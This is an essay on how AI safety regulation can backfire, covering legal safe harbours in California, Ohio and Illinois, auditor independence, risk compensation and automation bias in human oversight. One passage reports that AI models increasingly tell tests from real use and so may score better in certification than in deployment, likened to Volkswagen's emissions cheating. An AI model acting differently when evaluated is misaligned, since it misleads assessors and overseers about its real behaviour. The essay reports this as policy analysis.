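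Spending would be more direct evidence, if developers would disclose it. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* lists outside safety audits among the things developers might cut, and researchers could count those. But Illinois will require yearly audits from the largest developers starting in 2028, a month after the EU's duties begin, so the number of audits could rise even if developers were cutting back elsewhere. Researchers would do better to ask how many people work on safety for the uses the EU regulates, and how much those teams spend.

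They would also need to record how safe deployers' products were before the rules began. In both models, a strict minimum should raise safety, so an improvement under a strict rule wouldn't refute the critics, and a very low minimum should have no effect. The claim that weak rules backfire is best tested in industries where the new minimum is slightly below what firms already achieve. If developers there keep up their safety work and the finished products are as safe as before, the claim is wrong for those industries.

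## Whether certificates and legal shields make people less careful

If meeting a legal safety requirement also protects a developer from lawsuits, a developer that does more than the law requires has a reason to stop the extra work. This is moral hazard, because the people the developer harms then bear the loss. A certificate may also lead customers to stop checking a product themselves, since somebody else has already checked it.

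### A shield in numbers

Suppose a developer spends *x* million dollars on care, the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*), and an accident does $100 million of damage, all of which the developer must pay for. Raising its spending from $8 million to $9 million cuts the chance of an accident from 11.1% to 10%, which saves $1.1 million in expected damages, more than the extra $1 million it costs. The next million would save only $0.9 million, so the developer stops at $9 million.

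Now the legislature adds a safe harbour, a provision that protects a party from liability if it has met stated conditions. A developer that spends at least $4 million on care owes nothing after an accident. Before, the developer expected to lose $19 million, with $9 million going to care and $10 million to damages. It now cuts its spending on care to $4 million because it would lose nothing more, and the chance of an accident doubles to 20%.

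Many firms couldn't pay $100 million, however. A firm that can pay only $16 million treats an accident as a $16 million loss, so without the safe harbour it spends $3 million on care and has a 25% chance of an accident. Its total expected loss is then $7 million, so it prefers to spend $4 million on care and owe nothing. This lowers its chance of an accident to 20%, so the safe harbour makes this firm more careful even though it makes the richer firm less careful.

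In general, a firm that can pay *A* million spends √*A* − 1 without a safe harbour.

| Most the firm can pay | Care without the shield | Chance of an accident | Care with the shield | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $9 million | 10% | $4 million | 20% |
| $25 million | $4 million | 20% | $4 million | 20% |
| $16 million | $3 million | 25% | $4 million | 20% |
| $4 million | $1 million | 50% | $1 million | 50% |

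The firm in the last row ignores the offer, because it expects to lose only $3 million without the shield and would have to spend $4 million to get it.

Whether a shield makes firms less careful therefore depends mainly on whether they could have paid for the harm they cause. It also depends on where the legislature sets the required level of care. A safe harbour set at $1 million would lead even the firm with $16 million to cut its spending on care from $3 million to $1 million. One set just below $7 million would lead that firm and the richest one to spend almost the same amount on care, and each would have about a 12.5% chance of an accident.

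A large AI developer can pay for the harm when its chatbot gives one customer bad advice, so a generous legal shield for such mistakes would probably make it less careful. No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and many small deployers couldn't pay for a single serious injury unless they had insurance. A shield that required real safety work might help with those harms.

As with weak minimum standards, this effect doesn't require a fixed rule. The richest firm would also cut its spending under a duty of "reasonable care" if it expected the courts to accept $4 million as enough.

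A shield can also be partial. If a certificate blocked half of the claims the richest firm would otherwise have to pay, the firm would spend about $6.1 million and have a 14% chance of an accident. If it blocked three-quarters of them, the firm would spend only the required $4 million, as it would with full immunity. The firm with $16 million would spend $4 million in both cases. A weak shield can therefore encourage poorer firms to take more care while reducing rich firms' care less than full immunity would.

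### How California's shield disappeared

California's SB 813 began as an almost complete shield against lawsuits over injuries caused by certified AI products. The March 2025 draft, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have had the state's attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have defeated a lawsuit against its developer or the companies using it, unless the misconduct was intentional.

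The committee imagined a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Her family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The committee thought deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, since it would be hard to show that a company that never looked had intended the harm. It expected developers to do little more than certification required, and feared that the certifying bodies would lower their standards to win customers.

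A group of academics and civil society experts supported the draft because they thought AI was changing too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could keep standards current. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. They thought careful companies therefore didn't need the new defence, and that it would give undeserved protection to careless companies with poor certificates. Business groups also opposed the bill, but they complained that its terms were vague and that industry had too small a role.

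In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the shield to a "rebuttable presumption". A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. Deployers lost their protection. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer lists the presumption in its summary of the January 2026 version, although a fiscal note in the same document still mentions it. TechNet, a technology trade group, then complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". The complaint is reasonable, because a firm has less reason to volunteer for an assessment that gives it no protection in court.

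A later draft offered a different reward. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the draft had one standard for complying with the law and an "advanced" standard for products that went substantially further. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, said this would give developers who exceeded the minimum a credible way to show it. The advanced standard would have discouraged developers from falling back to the minimum, but the legislature dropped both standards before passing the bill.

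### What the California laws do now

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires a state agency to set up a process by January 2028 for designating expert assessors, called independent verification organisations. It doesn't create a certificate for AI models, and no developer has to hire an assessor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can mention its audit in court, but the judge or jury may still find that the developer was careless. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

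The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do something close to this, so the law should create little moral hazard. If an audit defeated one claim in ten, for example, the richest firm in the calculation would cut its spending only from $9 million to about $8.5 million. California rejected the draft of SB 813 that critics cite as a legal shield.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the internal controls that AI companies need in order to comply with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not evaluate its own work or assign someone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars an individual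 auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of a job offer soon after it ends.

The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported the two bills together, calling them a "thoughtful and durable framework". After the signing, OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement, CIO Dive reports. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the same outlet that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

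Both laws state that California isn't endorsing anyone. Users may still take "audited by a state-registered auditor" to mean that a product is safe. AB 1405 requires the auditor to list in its report what it did not assess and any important gaps in its evidence, which would correct that impression if users read it. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

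### Stronger shields in Ohio and Illinois

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would keep the shield that California dropped. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) explains that a court would presume the defendant was not liable if a licensed body had verified the product against the risk that later caused the injury. To overcome this presumption, the injured person would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil courts usually require, that one of several listed kinds of misconduct caused the injury. The list includes recklessness and misleading the verifier, but not ordinary carelessness.

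The bill includes safeguards against moral hazard. A developer that hides a newly identified risk from the verifier, or ignores a correction the verifier orders, can lose its protection in court. The verifier must also withdraw its approval from a developer that won't cooperate with continuing checks. These provisions give a developer reasons to remain careful after verification, but less reason to search for unknown risks, because it only has to disclose the risks it finds.

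An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have required much less. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, it would have shielded frontier developers from liability for certain disasters if they had a public safety plan and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The shield covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill included no way to enforce the plan. OpenAI supported it as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and law professors told Munis that it required far too little.

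| Text | Who would be protected | What an injured person would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Developers and deployers of certified products | Intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, amendments of April 2025 | Developers of certified products | Evidence against the presumption of due care |
| California SB 813, as signed | Nobody automatically | The same as in any other case |
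| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | Defendants in cases about verified products | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury |
| Illinois SB 3444, April 2026 | Frontier developers with a public safety plan | Intentional or reckless conduct |

A large developer could pay for a $2 billion disaster, so the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 would have removed a real reason to be careful. For a $1 trillion disaster, which no developer could pay for, a shield might have made developers more careful if the state had demanded expensive precautions in return. But SB 3444 asked for a published plan, which costs very little, so it resembles the safe harbour set at $1 million, which makes even the poorer firm less careful.

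### Seat belts and careless drivers

Even a certificate with no effect in court could lead users to check an AI system less. This would be risk compensation, and the longest-running debate about it concerns cars.

From the mid-1960s, the United States required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman found that these rules had not reduced total road deaths, although engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. He used the years before regulation to predict how many people would have died without it. His figures over time suggested that fewer people inside cars were dying, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased. He concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

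If a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, she must crash twice as often to cancel the benefit, which would be a very large response. If she crashes 20% more often, her own risk of dying still falls by 40%, although the people she might hit face 20% more danger.

Later researchers looked for this behaviour more directly. Adrian Lund and Paul Zador watched drivers in Newfoundland before and after a seat-belt law, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, where the law had not changed. They recorded speed, following distance and behaviour at yellow lights, among other things, and found no sign that the newly belted drivers took more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as their seat-belt laws came into force. They found that more belt use reduced deaths overall, though it saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, and they found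 no significant evidence of more careless driving. In the Netherlands, however, Wiel Janssen found that people who normally drove without a belt went somewhat faster when they wore one.

The evidence is therefore strongly against Peltzman's claim that careless driving cancels the whole benefit, but it leaves room for a small effect among some drivers. This evidence is only a partial guide to AI certificates. Unlike a seat belt, which protects a driver who has stopped thinking about it, a certificate does nothing for a doctor who accepts a wrong dosage from a chatbot. Checking a chatbot's answers is also tedious, so people may be more willing to stop checking than to change how they drive.

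Certificates can also attract untrustworthy firms. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) examines privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable and the seal was too easy to get. Visitors who relaxed when they saw the seal were therefore worse off than those who ignored it. Another seal with stricter requirements did not have this problem, so the lesson is to make certificates hard to earn.

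### Passing the test without being safe

Even an honestly issued certificate shows only how a product behaved during the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. American regulators found that some cars on the road emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

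Carmakers also found legal ways to get better results in tests than on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide in normal driving than in official tests in 2001, and 42% more by 2015. Manufacturers had learned to exploit the tolerances in the test procedure. The rule's fixed form was partly to blame here, because engineers knew exactly which conditions the laboratory would use. The European Union responded with another fixed requirement. Since 2017, new models have also had to pass a pollution test on ordinary roads, where traffic and weather vary and the car's software can't detect a test as easily.

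AI systems may get misleadingly good test results even if nobody designs them to cheat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. An assessor who certifies a model on its test behaviour alone could therefore be wrong in good faith. Monitoring the model after release would be the nearest equivalent of testing a car on real roads.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

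Car owners in New York choose where to have their emissions tested, and a garage that fails too many cars may lose customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 28 million of these tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. The Senate committee feared the same race to the bottom among AI certifiers.

The best evidence on how to keep certificates from making people less careful comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories, 240 of which stayed under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and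 a central fund paid the auditors a set fee. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, such as soot, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit.

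The factories with independent auditors then polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollution. The worst polluters made most of the reduction. Both groups faced the same limits and penalties, so honest auditing made an existing fixed rule work better.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement. It does show that an audit can be almost worthless when the audited firm controls the auditor's income, and that this problem can be fixed.

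California's two laws deal with part of the problem. Under SB 813, a developer may pay its assessor at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. Under AB 1405, too, reasonable pay doesn't by itself compromise an auditor. But a developer can still choose its auditor and hire a different one the next year. The same arrangement gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to please their clients, and Illinois's compulsory audits also allow it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding in June 2026, similar to Gujarat's central fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money.

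Random assignment would be harder to copy because it needs a pool of qualified auditors. Industry groups told the legislature that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", and Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers. Repeat checks need far fewer people, since a regulator could have a second team redo one audit in ten and disqualify auditors whose results were badly wrong. But measuring dangerous behaviour in an AI model is less exact than measuring soot, so honest auditors will sometimes disagree.

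### Testing the claims on AI

Once California's assessors start work, researchers could study how assessment affects developers' safety spending and incident rates. Assessors will probably have more applicants than they can handle at first. If they chose the order by lottery, researchers could compare firms already assessed with similar firms still waiting. Comparing developers that volunteer with those that don't would be misleading, because the first to volunteer may be the more careful developers, or the less trustworthy ones, as with the privacy seals. Serious incidents are too rare for the study to work with frontier developers alone, so it would need hundreds of smaller companies that build products on their models.

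California's law gives too little protection to be a strong test of legal shields. Ohio's bill would be one if it passed. The moral hazard theory predicts that large firms able to pay for their accidents will cut safety spending after verification, while poorer firms will spend more to qualify. If the large firms spend as much as before and don't have more incidents, the theory is wrong for that shield. If all firms cut their spending, the state has probably set the requirements for verification too low.

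Even before any law passes, researchers could test whether certificates make users less careful. They could ask about 770 people to review a document drafted by an AI system, with one serious error planted in it. Half of them, chosen at random, would see a label saying that an independent auditor had assessed the system. If 50% of the people without the label and 40% of those with it catch the error, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group, the same size as each of the first two, could see a label that also lists what the auditor didn't check, to test whether disclosing these limits keeps people alert.

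A certificate could lead users to check less and still reduce the number of errors they miss, if certified systems make fewer errors. Suppose an uncertified system makes ten serious errors in a thousand documents and users catch six, so four get through. If a certified system makes five and its more trusting users catch two, three get through. But if the certified system also makes ten, and users catch the same share, six get through. To show whether the certificate does harm, the trial therefore has to be combined with a count of the errors that certified and uncertified systems make in ordinary use.

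## Whether mandated procedures weaken human judgement

Critics say mandated procedures can weaken human judgement in two ways. First, they say people who are legally required to check an AI system's output will soon approve whatever appears on the screen. Second, safety specialists at companies that build AI may spend so much time on required tests and reports that they have less time to think about dangers nobody has listed.

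### What Article 14 asks of a reviewer

Critics who make the first claim are often thinking of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the human oversight duty that starts in December 2027. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the firm that builds the software to enable the employer's reviewers to understand what the software can and can't do, interpret its rankings correctly, overrule them in any case and stop the system. The firm must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

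Most of the article sets a flexible standard. For example, it doesn't limit how many applications one person may review in a day. It contains one fixed procedure, which applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border guards.

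A second reviewer may help less than expected. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared pairs of people with individuals on simulated flight tasks. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automated system had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. However, the pairs worked together, whereas Article 14 requires separate checks. In the same study, training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems when the system gave no warning. The awareness that Article 14 asks for may therefore solve only part of the problem.

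### A duty that is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no EU law before the AI Act that names a cognitive bias. They trace the idea to a European Parliament warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and miss chances to improve their skills.

The article gives the duty to the firm that builds the system, but the employer controls much of what causes automation bias. A recruiter who has to review 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a warning on the screen won't give her more time. Another article requires the employer to choose reviewers with enough training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and hold employers responsible as well. They also see a considerable risk that builders will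 simply add a notice about the bias and consider their duty done.

A regulator would struggle to prove a breach. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer trusted the software too much, because she might have made the same mistake without it. Psychologists demonstrate this bias by giving people many decisions with known right answers, but hiring often has no agreed right answer. Suppose the software recommends three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the software's builder set as a test of fairness. A reviewer might still conclude that the employer had treated everyone fairly, and the law doesn't oblige her to accept the builder's test.

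Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check, for example, whether reviewers had approved decisions too quickly to have read them. They want the EU's harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. That would make part of Article 14 more like a fixed rule, so the critics' objection to set procedures would apply to it more directly.

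### How often people miss an AI system's errors

Recent experiments strongly support the claim that people rely too much on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who received correct advice. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may be due to the lack of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice.

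In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates. Without AI advice, participants chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI system's recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants were members of the public, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a similar problem among 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one.

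*Bias in the Loop* (2025) comes closest to testing a required procedure. Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. A law could cause the same problem if it made reviewers write a report whenever they overruled an AI system but let them approve its output with one click.

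As AI systems improve, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Most of these experiments show how people behave with AI advice, not that a legal requirement makes them less careful. Even without a law, an employer could ask its staff to check that advice, though some employers would have no human check at all. To show that an oversight rule weakens judgement, researchers would have to compare people who check AI because of the rule with people who would have made the decision some other way.

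### When a human check excuses a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) explains how weak human oversight could do more harm than none. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people can't reliably provide any of these protections, and that the promise of human oversight makes governments more willing to use algorithms they shouldn't trust.

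In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because a face-recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks oversight rules encourage this kind of blame by making the person nearest to the decision responsible for a system that someone else bought.

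Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. Human reviewers correct 15 of the errors but also overturn five correct decisions, so 40 errors remain. Suppose also that the agency would have rejected the algorithm as too unreliable if it hadn't been counting on the reviewers, and that its own staff would have made only 30 errors on the same claims. The promise of oversight has then led to ten more errors, even though the reviewers corrected more errors than they introduced.

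Green gives good evidence that human checks are weak, but only individual cases as evidence that they lead agencies to buy worse systems. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing error rates of systems that agencies buy with and without an oversight requirement.

Green complains that none of the seven documents defines "meaningful" involvement. That is a flexible standard, so his criticism also isn't mainly about fixed rules. He would require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, give evidence that any proposed human check works, and wait for public approval before using the algorithm. This procedure would also be mandatory, but it would move the hardest judgement from a hurried reviewer to the people who choose the system.

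### Whether better conditions restore the check

Many defenders of oversight reply that reviewers fail because of poor working conditions. They want employers to give reviewers fewer cases, better-designed software and real authority to say no. Green accepts that some improvement is likely. For example, people can do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy.

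Experience also helps people resist wrong automated suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists got 46% right and the least experienced got 20%.

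The best evidence for defenders of mandated procedures comes from a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff had other information about each family and the authority to disagree, which many reviewers lack.

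Green doubts that such improvements can solve the whole problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This argument is strongest when reviewers have only the information the algorithm uses. The workers in Allegheny County could add something because they had information that the algorithm lacked.

Some of the remedies would themselves be fixed rules. A legislature could limit how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour, much as it limits how many hours a lorry driver may work. A regulator could check compliance with such a limit far more easily than it could check whether a reviewer was aware of her own bias.

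### How employers leave New York City's hiring law

Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies depends partly on how much an employer relies on human judgement. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" has had to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the city's definition, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

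Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants. The first weights the score at 40% and the interview and CV at 30% each, so the law applies. The second weights the score and interview at 35% each and the CV at 30%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the second employer can say the law doesn't apply, even though its score may be just as biased.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early attempt to measure compliance. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers could verify audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

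These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have had no such software, and others may have used it in ways the law doesn't cover. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and don't have to explain why. But the journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that many employers were escaping the law by claiming some human involvement (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

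Weak enforcement made the problem worse. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of how the city had applied the law in its first two years. DLA Piper reports that the city had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and watching demonstrations of their tools. The department has since become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

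Better enforcement would not close the gap in the definition. A recruiter may officially give the software's score only a third of the weight and still choose the candidates it scores highest nine times out of ten, as some of Wilson's participants did. The law would then exempt the employer because of human judgement that nobody was exercising. A duty of "reasonable care" with the same definition would leave the same gap, so fixed rules in general are not the cause. But a precise test does show employers exactly how to document their hiring process to qualify for the exemption.

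Other laws are drafted differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Draft rules there would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates an employment decision, so adding a nominal human check wouldn't avoid the requirement. The EU AI Act has an exemption closer to New York's. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that builders may decide for themselves that a system falls outside the high-risk rules, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. But the exemption is narrower than New York's, because a system on the high-risk list that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

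### Working to rule

The second claim, about developers' own safety staff, is partly about time. Suppose ten specialists have four weeks to examine a model before its release, or 40 person-weeks. If required tests and reports take 25 of them, 15 remain for following up odd behaviour that no test covers. If the requirements grow to 35, only five remain, unless the company hires more people or delays the release. However, a manager in a hurry can cancel open-ended research, but not a test that the law requires. Without the law, the company might also have given the team only two weeks.

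Railway workers who want to protest without striking sometimes "work to rule", doing exactly what the rulebook says, and the trains run late. Normal service depends on staff knowing when a rule doesn't fit the situation. Andrew Hale and David Borys examined this problem in *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a two-part review of research on safety rules.

Hale and Borys found two views of rules in the literature. On one view, experts work out in advance the safest way to do a job, and workers who depart from it are making an error or committing a violation. On the other, rules can never cover everything that happens, so being skilled means knowing how to adapt them. Hale and Borys wanted to combine the two. They said managers should involve a rule's users in writing it, watch how it works in practice, and change it when workers keep having to depart from it.

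Under the three state laws on frontier AI, each developer writes its own safety framework, and the staff who test models can help to write it. But New York will also require the largest developers to follow the framework they publish. If a tester discovers halfway through an evaluation that a planned test is useless, the company may have to run it anyway or amend the framework before dropping it. A developer could reduce this problem by including a procedure for replacing tests in its framework, or it could promise so little that its staff never need to depart from the framework.

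No study has yet shown how any of these laws affects the way safety staff think. Hale and Borys drew on other industries and didn't measure how much a given rule weakens judgement, so their review supports the idea that rules can do this but doesn't show how large the effect is in AI.

### Surgical checklists before and after compulsion

Surgery offers a more direct comparison. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results from eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a 19-item checklist. Before operating, for example, the team had to confirm the patient's identity and the planned procedure aloud. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications from 11% to 7%. The study covered 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it.

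Ontario made hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes, although the hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time.

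Critics of fixed procedures can read this contrast as a sign that a useful conversation became a box to tick. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical errors, suggested in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams probably weren't really using the checklist. But the contrast between the studies is smaller than it looks. The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, and the death rate fell most in its four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer ones it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a very slight rise.

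Voluntary use of a checklist had better results in South Carolina, where 14 hospitals completed a programme that helped surgical teams adopt one. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other 44 hospitals went from 3.50% to 3.71%. The 14 hospitals had chosen to take part and stayed until the end, so they may have been improving anyway.

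None of these studies found that a compulsory checklist made surgeons worse. The rule may have achieved little in Ontario, but critics would need to show that it did harm. As part of the checklist, surgeons also had to tell the team about any critical or unexpected steps ahead, which they couldn't do properly without thinking about the particular patient. An AI regulator could include a similar question in a required test.

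### Skills lost to machines and skills lost to rules

People who warn of lost skills often cite studies of workers who used AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared bowel examinations done without AI before and after four centres in Poland began using AI to find growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so something else that changed over the same months may explain part of the fall.

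If the doctors did lose skill, they probably lost it because the AI had been doing the looking for them. No rule told them how to look. The study therefore provides little evidence about how following a fixed procedure affects people, and most of the research on lost skills has the same limitation. A fixed rule could even prevent this kind of loss, for example by requiring doctors to do one examination in five without AI.

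Practising a set procedure can keep people from seeing a simpler solution when the procedure fails. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 by filling the largest jar and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. The same steps solved the next few problems. Then he gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The practised steps leave 42, but filling the 28-unit jar and pouring off 3 leaves 25. Many people who had practised the steps missed this solution, while most people who hadn't practised them solved the problem easily.

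A safety tester who has run the same 50 tests on ten models might similarly overlook a simple fault that none of the tests covers. But Luchins's participants could still subtract. They had stopped looking for other methods, and he found that a warning not to be blind helped some of them. If set procedures affect safety staff in the same way, a reminder to look beyond the list may be enough, whereas a skill that has faded from lack of use takes practice to restore.

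### A trial with planted errors

Ordinary compliance tests can't easily show whether human oversight is effective, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Researchers could find out by adding a third group to the randomised hospital trial described earlier. Nurses with the same training and time would review AI-written summaries of doctors' notes. One group would follow a fixed checklist, another would have only the aim of preventing harm, and the third would get both, with a blank space at the end of the checklist for anything else that could hurt the patient.

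The researchers plant familiar faults that are on the checklist, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, and novel faults that are not on it, such as a summary that mixes up two patients' histories. They score the two kinds separately because a checklist could easily help with one and hurt with the other. The table shows an invented result.

| Instruction | Familiar faults caught | Novel faults caught | All faults caught if 10% are novel | All faults caught if 50% are novel |
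|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 80% | 30% | 75% | 55% |
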